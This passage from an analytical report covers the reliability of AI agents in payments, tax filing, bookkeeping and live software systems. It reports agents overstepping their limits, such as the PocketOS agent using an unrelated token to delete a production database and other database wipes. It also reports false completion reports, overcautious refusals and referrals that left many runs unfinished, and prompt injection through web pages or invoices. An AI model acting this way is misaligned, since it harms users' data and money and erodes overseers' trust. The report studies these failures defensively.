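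### Six faults and seven invariants

Yin assumes that any of six things can go wrong:

1. The model misunderstands the request and previews the wrong transaction.
2. The balance or another condition changes between the preview and the payment.
3. After sending the payment, the software can't tell whether it went through.
4. The model calls the payment tool again, for example after an error.
5. The same request arrives twice because a network resends it.
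6. The request comes from another program acting for the user, and not from the user directly.

The design responds with seven *invariants*, which are conditions the system must always maintain.

| Invariant | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm gate | Makes the signing key available only after confirmation of a specific preview |
| 2. Pre-state sufficiency | Reads the current balance from the blockchain just before signing, and stops if it is too low |
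| 3. Post-state observability | Looks for the transaction for up to 12 seconds, then reports "uncertain" and not "failed" |
| 4. No phantom success | Doesn't report success until the transaction is visible on the blockchain |
| 5. Scoped delegation | Limits each program that acts for the user to a list of permitted actions |
| 6. Plan-level retry safety | Blocks a second attempt until a check shows that the first had no effect |
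| 7. Idempotent intent receiver | Returns the earlier response if an identical request arrives within 30 seconds |

An operation is idempotent if requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but raising it by one degree is not. Payments are idempotent only if someone designs them to be.

### Why the proof works

Execution fidelity fails only if a transaction takes effect without having been previewed, takes effect in a form that differs from its preview, or takes effect more than once. The proof rules out each case in turn.

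No transaction can spend the user's money without a signature from the user's key. The confirm gate makes the key available only for the previewed transaction, and each session has only one preview, so no other transaction can be signed. If another program made the request, that program also needs permission for that type of action.

If the balance fell after the preview and the software reduced the amount to fit, the payment would differ from the one the user previewed. The balance check prevents this by stopping the payment entirely.

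Duplicate payments can arise in three ways, each needing a separate remedy. The payment tool might report that a payment failed when it went through, prompting a retry, so invariants 3 and 4 rule out false reports. The model might repeat the call anyway, so invariant 6 blocks a repeat until the blockchain has been checked. A network might also deliver the request twice before the model is involved, in which case invariant 7 catches the second copy.

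Only the first fault, misunderstanding the user, can then cause an unintended transaction. This is a real improvement because it reduces a long list of concerns to one comparison between a request and a short preview.

The result holds only if the code is correct and impossible to bypass, the keys are secure, the blockchain does not rewrite its recent history, and the service that reports balances is accurate.

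The paper's Invariant 6 allows a retry once the first attempt has had no effect, but a transaction still waiting in the network's queue has had no effect yet and could go through after the retry. On Ethereum, a retry can prevent both from going through by reusing the first attempt's sequence number, because the network accepts only one transaction per number from each account. The published pseudocode for the payment tool also does not compare the confirmed transaction with the earlier preview, although the written invariant requires them to match. The deployed code may include this check.

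### What the theorem leaves out

Misunderstood requests are much more dangerous when nobody sees the preview. A scheduled agent runs while the user is away, so the only check is whether the agent has permission for that type of action. In Yin's example, an agent with permission to make transfers interprets "send one unit" as ten, previews ten, and sends ten exactly once. This satisfies execution fidelity, but the user asked for one. Yin considers limits on amounts and recipients the most valuable addition to the system.

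The theorem also treats each transaction separately. If a job requires exchanging one token for another and then moving the new token to a second blockchain, the first step may succeed and the second fail. Both steps satisfy execution fidelity, but the user is left with a token they didn't want on a blockchain where they can't use it.

The preview of an exchange shows the expected proceeds, but other traders can see the pending transaction and trade ahead of it, leaving the user with a worse rate. Yin acknowledges that none of the seven invariants prevents this. An order with a minimum acceptable price can limit the loss, but it may go unfilled.

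### The swap that happened twice

The sixth invariant came from a real mistake. On April 30, 2026, a scheduled agent was using 200 USDT, another token designed to be worth a dollar, to make its daily purchase of Bitcoin. The payment tool reported that the purchase had failed, so the agent tried again, but the first purchase had gone through. The two transactions appeared on the Ethereum blockchain three minutes apart, and the user had spent 400 USDT instead of 200.

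Yin had already changed the payment tool after an earlier near miss, but the agent that called it still treated the tool's first response as final. The later rule would have required the agent to look for the first purchase before trying again, and the agent would have found it.

As with Andy's double currency exchange, the user could sell the surplus. Buying and reselling it at 1% per exchange would cost about $4, plus or minus any change in the price. The same mistake with a $5,000 payment to a stranger could cost the whole $5,000.

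A payment tool that can return only "sent" or "failed" must return one of them even when the outcome is unclear. The agent may pay twice if the tool wrongly returns "failed", and nobody looks for the missing payment if it wrongly returns "sent". If the tool can also return "uncertain", the agent knows to find out what happened before doing anything else. A company's agent that reports whether it has paid an invoice also needs an "unknown" option.

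Waiting before retrying an unconfirmed payment usually costs less than retrying immediately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a $5,000 payment went through, and that a duplicate could not be recovered. Retrying immediately has an expected cost of $500, while checking again in an hour might cost a $5 late fee.

Another duplicate nearly occurred the next day, though the agent made no error. An outside service sent a request that started a run to rebalance the user's holdings. The request succeeded, but the service received an error message and resent it eight seconds later. Yin added the 30-second memory of invariant 7 in response.

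The length of that memory is a compromise. A copy that arrives after 31 seconds counts as a new request, while a user who wants two identical purchases within 30 seconds may get only one. A better method is to have the sender attach a unique code to each intended payment and reuse it only for retries. The payment company Stripe offers such codes, called idempotency keys, and Yin compares the invariant to them. An agent can still defeat this method by generating a new code for every attempt, so the code should be tied to the invoice rather than the tool call.

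### When "false" counted as true

The confirm gate failed at one point because some of the software that passed requests to the payment tool sent the wrong type of value. The tool expected a true or false value showing whether the transaction had been confirmed, but this software sent false as the text "false". Python counts any non-empty text as true when testing it as a condition, so the tool treated unconfirmed transactions as confirmed and could sign one that nobody had approved.

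The model's output correctly indicated that there was no confirmation, and the rule in the design was also right. The theorem didn't apply because it assumes that the code is correct, and the code was not. Yin fixed the tool so that it interprets such text explicitly. Yin recommends using the theorem as a guide to where to look for faults.

A developer could find this bug with one test that sends the tool the word "false" and checks that no money moves. A tool that rejected any value it didn't recognize would be better still, because a missing or misspelled confirmation would then stop the payment.

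### Sixty difficult prompts

To test the complete system, Yin wrote 60 prompts to provoke the failures seen in earlier use. A response passed if it produced the expected outcome. When the right outcome was not to pay, the agent could pass by declining, asking a question or showing a preview.

| Model | With the safeguards | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% | 71.5 points |
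| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.7% | 10.0% | 76.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3 points |

Gemini gained so little from the safeguards because it declined to use the payment tools on 46 of the 60 prompts even without them. Yin concludes that testing safeguards on a single model is nearly worthless, since the choice of model can produce almost any result. This conclusion is persuasive and applies to many other agent safety products. A fourth model, GPT-5-nano, often ran out of time, so its results are of little use.

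The preview step alone probably explains part of the large differences for Claude and MiniMax. With the safeguards, trying to use a payment tool could lead to a preview, which often counted as a pass. Without them, each model received one prompt, and the tester only recorded whether it tried to use a payment tool. No tool ran, and the model had no chance to reconsider, so the 10% figures don't mean that nine in ten of these requests would have led to a loss.

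Yin also tested his own system, using prompts that targeted the failures it was built to prevent. A Gemini model graded the responses, and one of the models tested was the same version of Gemini. The data remain private because they could identify the owner of a real wallet, so nobody else can check the figures.

The evidence for individual invariants is mixed. Switching off the balance check or the rule against phantom success changed the three models' scores by less than four points. The models could look up balances with another tool, and the test was too small to detect a modest effect. For the other five invariants, Yin wrote small programs that imitate the relevant code. With the retry rule or the duplicate filter switched off, the programs passed none of 20 cases. These results confirm that the code works as intended, but they do not measure how often a user would need it.

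The proof is more useful than the percentages because a developer can use it to find which type of duplicate a system still allows, even without trusting the test results.

### Safe but unfinished purchases

The system's record in regular use shows what this caution can cost. Its scheduled agent for buying Bitcoin ran 87 times, with these results:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase completed | 28 | 32% |
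| Agent referred the purchase to the user | 28 | 32% |
| Payment tool reported an error | 21 | 24% |
| Safety stop | 10 | 11% |

Yin reports no duplicates among these runs. The April duplicate was also a scheduled purchase, so the count apparently leaves out the period before the retry rule. But about two-thirds of the runs didn't finish by themselves, so preventing misexecution had caused a good deal of non-delivery.

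Some of the 21 errors would probably have occurred even in a system without the safeguards, for example because no service could carry out the exchange. The agent asks the user for help when it can't tell whether a purchase went through, so some of the purchases it referred to the user may have been completed. The user still has to check those purchases, which defeats much of the purpose of scheduling them.

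Yin treats the share of blocked runs as a minimum estimate of false alarms because nobody was attacking the system. That seems to be a mistake, since some runs should be blocked even when there is no attack, as the April duplicate shows. The share is closer to a maximum estimate.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the payment. Suppose that referring 28 purchases to the user prevents one duplicate. If the duplicate would cost $4 to undo, the user might reasonably prefer an occasional duplicate to answering 28 questions. If it is an unrecoverable $5,000 payment, each question saves about $179 on average. A missed payment can also be expensive. Skipping a day's Bitcoin purchase matters little to most people, but missing payroll is a serious problem for a company.

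An agent could probably avoid many of these questions by checking again after ten minutes or an hour, since a payment that isn't visible after 12 seconds may be visible by then. It would need to ask the user only if the outcome was still unclear or the payment couldn't wait.

### Attacks

An attacker may also cause an agent to make a wrong payment, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page or invoice that the agent reads, or by taking over a computer the agent trusts. Execution fidelity offers limited protection, because the system may be faithfully carrying out a payment the attacker chose. In October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance after compromising employees' computers over several months. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*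 (2026), one of Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers gain control of two developers' systems. How much this mattered is disputed. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) treats AI-assisted programming as central. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI makes hacking much easier. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal points out that every other step used familiar methods and "none of it required a model". Segal's narrower account best fits the published sequence of events, but it doesn't settle whether the attackers could have reached those two developers without the tool.

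### How final different payments are

The cost of a wrong payment depends on how the money is sent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts ordinary web services, where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, with blockchain transactions, which are final. Its example of a web service is a weather lookup, which makes the contrast too stark. A bank's payment service also works over the web, and a mistaken wire can be nearly as hard to recover as a blockchain transfer.

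The table describes the usual position in the United States. Details vary with the provider and the type of customer.

| Method | When the user can stop it | What can bring the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Until the merchant completes the sale, and sometimes later | A refund, or a dispute through the card issuer |
| Bank debit | Usually for a short time before it is due | A refund, or a return through the bank if the debit was unauthorized |
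| Wire | Until the bank executes it | Usually the recipient's consent, or a court |
| Blockchain transfer | Until the network includes it in the ledger, and only with some networks and wallets | The recipient's consent, or a freeze by a company that controls the asset |
| Exchange trade | Until another trader accepts the order | An opposite trade at the current price, or cancellation by the exchange if the price was clearly wrong |

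A final transaction does not necessarily cause a large loss. A completed share trade is almost always final, but the buyer of widely traded shares can resell them within seconds. The cost is small unless the price has moved or the position is enormous, as it was at Knight. A wire to the wrong person is also final, but the sender has no asset to resell to recover the money.

Blockchain transfers can sometimes be stopped after they are recorded. The ledger keeps the transaction, but the money may pass through a company that can block it. Reuters reports that Binance froze about $2.85 billion after the theft, or about 45% of the total. Frozen assets still have to be recovered, and few people who mistype an address will get that much help.

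Cards give consumers the best chance of recovering their money. US credit card users generally have 60 days after the statement to dispute a billing error. Consumers have a similar period to report an unauthorized bank debit, but businesses usually have much less. For an agent that must pay without asking, a card is therefore safer than a wire, even if the fees are higher.

These protections mostly cover merchant errors and payments the customer didn't authorize, and an agent's mistake may be neither. The customer gave the agent access, and US rules on electronic transfers generally don't count a payment as unauthorized if it was made by someone the customer had given access to. But regulators wrote those rules with people in mind, and *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. If an agent orders two printers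 instead of one and the shop delivers both, the shop has filled the order correctly. A card dispute may well fail, and the user's best option is probably to return the second printer while the shop still accepts returns.

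## Filing tax returns and keeping accounts

A wrong tax return can go unnoticed for a year or more, whereas a duplicate payment shows up on the next bank statement. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, accepts electronic returns after only automatic checks on details such as names and Social Security numbers. It then usually has three years to charge more tax, or six if the return leaves out a large share of the taxpayer's income. There is no time limit if nobody files a return. Bookkeeping errors can last as long, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's closing balances.

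### From documents to a filed return

Tax filing can go wrong at every step. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides it into collecting the documents, entering their contents into tax software, and calculating the return. The taxpayer then reviews and signs the return, and the software sends it to the IRS.

| Step | Possible error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | The agent misses a bank's report of $900 in interest | The IRS, which gets its own copy, often a year or more later |
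| Classifying entries | It lists a family flight as business travel | The taxpayer, or an auditor who asks for the receipt |
| Calculating | It uses the wrong income limit for a credit | Anyone who runs the same figures through other tax software |
| Review and signature | The taxpayer looks only at the refund | Perhaps nobody until an audit |
| Submitting | The IRS rejects the file, but the agent reports it as filed | Anyone who looks for the IRS's acceptance notice |

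Misclassification is probably the hardest of these to catch, because all the later arithmetic can be correct even when the flight is in the wrong category, and the IRS has no outside record of why the family flew.

Calculation errors are easier to find but spread further, because most lines of a return depend on earlier ones. In one of Bock and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty threshold on the form for a health insurance credit. The error carried over to a second form and then to the main return from line 17 onwards.

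### Nearly correct returns

In 2025, Bock and colleagues at Column Tax, which sells tax software, tested four models on 51 invented federal returns for fairly simple situations. The models received all of each taxpayer's information in organized form, so the test covered only the calculation. Under the strict rule, a return passed if every line checked was exactly right. A lenient rule allowed each line to be off by up to $5.

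The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of lines right but only 32% of returns under the strict rule and 52% under the lenient one. Many of the small differences came from the tax table. Taxpayers with taxable income under $100,000 must look up their tax in an IRS table that groups incomes into $50 bands. For a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets directly and got $2,789, while the table gives $2,792.

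Bock and colleagues consider the strict score the only one that matters, because the IRS expects exact returns. That is the right standard for tax software, but the lenient score is a better guide to financial harm, since a $3 error costs the taxpayer almost nothing. Even by the lenient score, almost half of the best model's returns had at least one line that was wrong by more than $5.

### Tests in 2026

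Models have improved since then, though less than their progress in mathematics might suggest. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 on TaxCalcBench returns for the 2025 tax year. The model got 38% of the returns exactly right without web search. With web search, it got 66% exactly right and 78% right under the lenient rule.

*TaxLab*, a test from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, is closer to real filing. It has 55 invented taxpayers. The agent starts with a blank return, a collection of IRS guidance and only some of the facts. It has to get the rest from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the exact question asked. An accountant chose which fields count.

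Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64% of returns perfectly, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most fields right, 91.9%, and reached the correct final result on 81.8% of returns. Since at most 64% of Fable's returns were perfect, at least 17.8% had the correct result but a wrong entry elsewhere. Such errors are easy to miss and can matter later, for example if the wrong entry is a loss that the taxpayer carries into the next year.

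An agent can be highly accurate on single entries and still make mistakes on many returns. If a return has 50 entries and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 61% of returns will have no errors. In practice, errors cluster. DAPLab found that Opus 5.5's error rate on medical and dental deductions was 5.2 times its average.

micro1's *Realm* shows where accuracy falls, though for models from spring 2026 and in the company's own test. Agents received a taxpayer's documents and had to prepare the whole return. They passed about 50% of the checks on copied figures, 40% of those on intermediate totals and 23% of those on final values such as the refund.

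Models show a similar gap between partial and complete answers on business tax. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) poses research questions, mostly about corporate tax, and grades each answer against an expert's checklist. Missing an essential item reduces the score for that question to zero. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, earned 77.6% of the available credit but included every required element in its answers to only 49.2% of questions.

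### Models that write the tax program

Han and colleagues got much better results by having models translate the tax forms into a program with one small function for each box. They ran the program on practice returns from an open-source tax package, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. GPT-6's finished program then correctly calculated every new return it was tested on, for both the 2024 and 2025 tax years.

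The comparison with GPT-6's 66% is not exact, because the 2025 percentages only make sense if the models working alone were tested on 50 returns and the programs on 40. But the difference in accuracy is too large for that to explain. Even GPT-6's first draft of the 2025 program, before any repairs, got 95% of returns right.

A perfect score on these returns doesn't show that the program is correct for everyone, because they tested only about 73% of its branches, the alternative calculations it can choose between. When Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with reference versions, they found six errors in Opus's functions and one in the reference versions.

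A program also repeats its mistakes. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got 91% of boxes right but only 35% of returns, mainly because of an error in the line that calculates the refund. Every taxpayer due a refund would have received a wrong return. But a developer could fix that line once for all of them, which isn't possible when a model calculates each return afresh.

A Brazilian test also favors fixed rules, and it measures errors in money. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in the accounts and tax filings of invented companies and had agents audit them. Each false alarm cost 250 reais of staff time. For a missed error that takes judgment to find, the cost was

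Cost = p × 1.75 × v

Here v is the value affected, the factor of 1.75 adds a 75% fine, and p is an assumed probability that the tax authority investigates. At p = 15%, missing a 10,000-real error has an expected cost of 2,625 reais.

With clean scans, the best agent's audits cost an average of 5,699 reais per company, compared with 108 reais for a program of fixed rules. With poor scans, the averages were 5,986 reais for the agent and 4,937 for the program. In a later round, audits cost less when a vision model only transcribed the pages and the program made the judgments than when an agent added its own findings to the program's.

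The rules had an advantage because Theodoro and Theodoro knew which types of error they had planted. In a separate test, the agent caught all 15 errors that depended on a delivery date in an unfamiliar format, while the rules caught none. Theodoro and Theodoro call the later results exploratory because one of their validity checks failed.

For now, it makes sense for an agent to gather and sort the documents, a fixed program to do the calculations, and a person to check the classifications.

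### How one entry affects later months

Suppose a shop pays $12,000 in January for a year's insurance. It should record a cost of $1,000 each month. If its agent records the whole payment in January, that month's profit is $11,000 too low, and profit in each of the next eleven months is $1,000 too high. The year's total is correct, but by then the owner may have cut staff hours because of the January figures.

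Other errors don't correct themselves. If the owner lends the shop $6,000 and the agent records it as a sale, the profit is $6,000 too high and the debt is missing from every later balance sheet. The shop may also pay tax on the loan. A bank reconciliation wouldn't catch the mistake, because the amounts match the bank's record. The owner, or an accountant at the end of the year, might spot the missing loan.

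In 2025, Penrose's AccountingBench tested how such errors build up by having models keep a real software company's books for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later, balances differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data and then struggled to correct the entries.

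*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 160 tasks at ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The best model in July, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Given eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, or more than 2.6% right every time.

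These tasks are harder than average, because Benchek and colleagues chose ones on which three earlier models scored poorly. The agents also couldn't ask anyone a question, as a junior accountant would. Each company is frozen at the end of one month, so the test doesn't show whether errors still build up over a year with newer models.

In an example from the public practice set, a law firm had recorded $23,500 in outside attorneys' fees as its own expense, when it should have recorded them as an advance on a client's behalf. The fees were missing from both records of client advances. Both showed zero, so the model Muse Spark 1.1 concluded that they agreed and missed the error. In another case, Claude Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

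*FinBalance* (2026) tests a model's entries as well as the balance sheet it reports. A program applies the entries to the opening balances and checks whether the result matches the correct balance sheet. A business doesn't have a correct balance sheet to check against, but it can apply its agent's entries in the same way and compare the result with the balance sheet the agent reported. If the two differ, the reported balances don't follow from the entries. Some of the test's document sets contain deliberate contradictions, which the model is supposed to point out instead of inventing a balance.

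Customers can also lose their bookkeeping when the provider fails. Bench, a bookkeeping firm that had planned to automate its work, closed suddenly in December 2024, when many of its nearly 40,000 customers needed their accounts for the year.

### Two months late or $5,000 wrong

Suppose two people have returns due on April 15. Ana's agent doesn't file hers until June 15, when she also pays the $10,000 she owes. Ben's agent files on time but understates his tax by $5,000.

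The IRS charges 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month that a return is late, up to 25%. It also charges 0.5% a month for late payment and subtracts that from the filing penalty while both apply. Ana therefore owes:

- Late filing: 2 × 4.5% × $10,000 = $900
- Late payment: 2 × 0.5% × $10,000 = $100

Her total is $1,000. The minimum penalty for returns more than 60 days late is only about $500, so it doesn't change the result.

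Ben may owe an accuracy penalty of 20% of the $5,000, which is also $1,000. It applies if he was negligent or if the understatement was "substantial", which for most individuals means more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax. His error of exactly $5,000 is not substantial, so the penalty depends on whether he was negligent. He also has to pay the missing $5,000, which he owed anyway.

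These sums leave out any penalty for paying too little tax during the year, as well as interest, which is charged on the unpaid tax from April 15 and on the penalties.

The two totals match only because of the amounts chosen. Ana's penalty is for non-delivery and depends on how late her return is. It is close to certain, since the IRS knows when the return arrived, and it would have grown by $500 a month until the fifth month if she had waited longer. Ben is penalized for misexecution, based on the size of his error. His penalty doesn't grow each month, but it also depends on whether the IRS finds the error and how careful he was.

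The cost of non-delivery is also much easier to reduce. Ana's agent could have requested an automatic six-month extension to file, which would have left her with only the $100 late-payment penalty. If she had been due a refund, she would have owed no penalty for filing late. The IRS also often waives late penalties for people with three clean years, but that waiver doesn't cover the accuracy penalty. An agent that can't finish a reliable return by the deadline should therefore request the extension, and the taxpayer should pay an estimate of the tax owed, because filing a guess on time could cost more.

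### What an amended return can undo

Hua and colleagues treat a tax filing as a fee-only job, even though they warn about penalties, audits and disputes. Hsu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, classing it as irreversible with legal effect. They were writing about financial firms, though, so they may have had in mind banks' reports to regulators more than personal tax returns.

A taxpayer can usually correct a return. A corrected return filed before the deadline can replace the original. After the deadline, the taxpayer files an amended return, and can generally claim a refund within three years of filing the original return or two years of paying the tax, whichever is later.

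Amending a return corrects the tax and can also remove a penalty. If Ben finds his mistake after six months, and amends and pays before the IRS contacts him about the return, he will generally avoid the 20% penalty. Assuming a 7% interest rate, he would owe about $180 in interest. If the IRS found the error after 18 months and judged him negligent, he would owe the $1,000 penalty and about $660 in interest.

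But an amendment can't change the date on which Ana filed. Ben still has to pay the interest and the fee for preparing the correction, and he may have to amend a state return as well. Some choices become final at the deadline. For example, a married couple who file jointly can't switch to separate returns afterwards.

Hua and colleagues' warning is therefore right, but their fee-only classification doesn't hold for any taxpayer who could owe a penalty. Refunding a $100 fee would cover a tenth of Ana's or Ben's penalty. "Irreversible" accurately describes the legal act of filing, but it overstates the financial damage from most mistakes if someone finds them early.

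### Who answers for the error

The taxpayer signs the return under penalty of perjury and owes the correct tax no matter who makes a mistake on it. Others can only affect who pays any penalty for the mistake.

US courts have upheld late-filing penalties against people who relied on someone else to file. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor had relied on a lawyer to file an estate tax return, which arrived three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because meeting a deadline takes no special expertise. A federal appeals court applied the same rule to electronic filing in *Lee v. United States* (2023), after an accountant had failed to get three years of returns filed. A taxpayer whose AI agent wrongly reports that it has filed a return would probably be penalized too.

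Courts are more forgiving about the content of a return. A taxpayer can often avoid the accuracy penalty by showing that they gave a competent adviser all the facts and followed the advice in good faith. Blaming software rarely works. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court rejected a taxpayer's reliance on TurboTax, reasoning that such a program is only as good as the information entered into it. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), a decision that doesn't bind other cases, the court excused a man who made a single data-entry mistake but was otherwise careful.

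None of these cases involved an AI agent, which does some of an adviser's work but is sold as software. Treasury rules define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a person, so an agent's answer is unlikely to count as advice. It is safer to assume that courts will expect the taxpayer to have checked the agent's entries.

A paid preparer must sign the return too. If the return understates the tax because of a position with no reasonable basis in law, the preparer can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is larger. A client may also be able to sue the preparer for negligence. The preparer keeps these duties even when an agent drafts the return.

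The software seller's responsibility depends mostly on its contract with the customer. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, has long promised to pay penalties and interest caused by a calculation error in its software. That promise doesn't cover the tax itself or mistakes in what the customer enters, which suits a program in which the customer types in every figure. When an agent makes the entries by reading the documents and choosing the categories, a guarantee limited to calculations would leave the customer to pay for the agent's classification mistakes.

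## Changing code and live systems

Software developers can usually correct a mistake much faster than a taxpayer can. They keep code in a repository that stores every earlier version, so undoing a bad change may take only minutes. But a coding agent can run commands, and a single command can delete a company's live database without altering any code.

### How a routine task can end in data loss

Most software companies run at least two copies of their product. Customers use the *production* system, while developers try out changes on a *staging* system or another test copy. Deleting a test database may waste an hour of someone's time, but deleting the production database stops the service and permanently loses the data unless there is a usable backup.

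Publicly reported deletions often follow a similar course:

1. The agent meets an obstacle in a routine task, such as a password that doesn't work or a database that doesn't match the code.
2. It has, or finds, a credential that permits much more than the task requires.
3. It mistakes the production system for a test system, or assumes that a command will affect only the test system.
4. It runs one command that deletes data immediately.
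5. The same command or credential also reaches the backups.

An agent can do serious damage without all five steps, but the fifth largely determines whether an outage becomes a permanent loss.

The problem affects more than one developer's models. The Replit agent that deleted a founder's database in 2025 did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro describes losing every table while trying to fix an administrator's access. An agent also reportedly erased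 the finished edit of a Swedish television season in October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the database. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

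The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about a day later. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging system when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume* (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program use an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

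The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

The recent backups seemed to have disappeared too. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts didn't exist in the restored database.

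Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduces an April 27 message in which Crane announced the recovery. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer had all of its data back.

Many accounts of the incident leave out this ending or get other details wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, still lists "significant data loss". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an Amazon key, whereas Crane and Abdelwahab describe a Railway token.

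Crane and Abdelwahab published the same deletion request, so there is little doubt about what the agent did. They disagree more about Railway's role.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token can do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | Railway required no confirmation | This older route deleted at once, while the website allowed 48 hours to undo |
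| Backups | Railway keeps them on the volume they are meant to protect | Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable |

Abdelwahab's account of the backups fits the outcome better, since Railway could only have recovered the data if a copy had survived. But Crane had good reason to think the data was gone, because according to Railway's documentation, as he quotes it, wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

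### The agent, the token and the backups

The model made at least two mistakes at PocketOS. It used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and it deleted something without asking. It probably also believed the deletion would affect only the staging system, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed and had violated every principle it was given, which many headlines called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such statements are generated text and do not show real understanding, and Futurism notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The deletion request is much better evidence than the agent's later explanation.

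The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a Railway volume isn't a git command. The rule's purpose clearly covers the deletion, but a filter that enforced only its wording would have let the request through.

Railway's permissions made the mistake possible. The token could delete any volume in the account, it was in a file the agent could read, and the deletion took effect immediately. The same kind of mistake can happen without an AI agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that this type of request deletes a volume immediately and permanently.

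The recovery succeeded because a copy survived the deletion, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used. The recovery also depended on Railway's cooperation, which customers can't count on. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked for help with a project deleted months earlier and received an automated reply that Railway doesn't restore data after user-initiated deletions.

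Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours and now also delays the deletion of backups. These changes would probably have prevented the rental companies' disruption that Saturday, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. The data was eventually recovered, but the companies had to do work by hand that weekend.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

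In the second incident, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, wiped the database of a developer's personal website within ten minutes. The developer had deliberately given it access, and had built the site with weaker models that had never wiped the database. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to July 28 and quotes the developer's Reddit post.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of the developer's account. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and connected the agent directly to the production database, hosted by Supabase. The agent was allowed to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the content and the *schema* (the database's structure of tables and columns).

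The deletion came from a tool called Prisma. Developers change a database schema through *migrations*, which are files of commands that run in a fixed order. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma first wipe a disposable copy of the database, called a *shadow database*, and then replay the existing migrations in it. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing two schemas, but specified the production database as the shadow database. Prisma wiped the production database and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

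All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about tools and 21 comparison setups. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped a few minutes later, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame for destroying the database. Unlike the false completion reports described earlier, this message let the developer start repairs at once.

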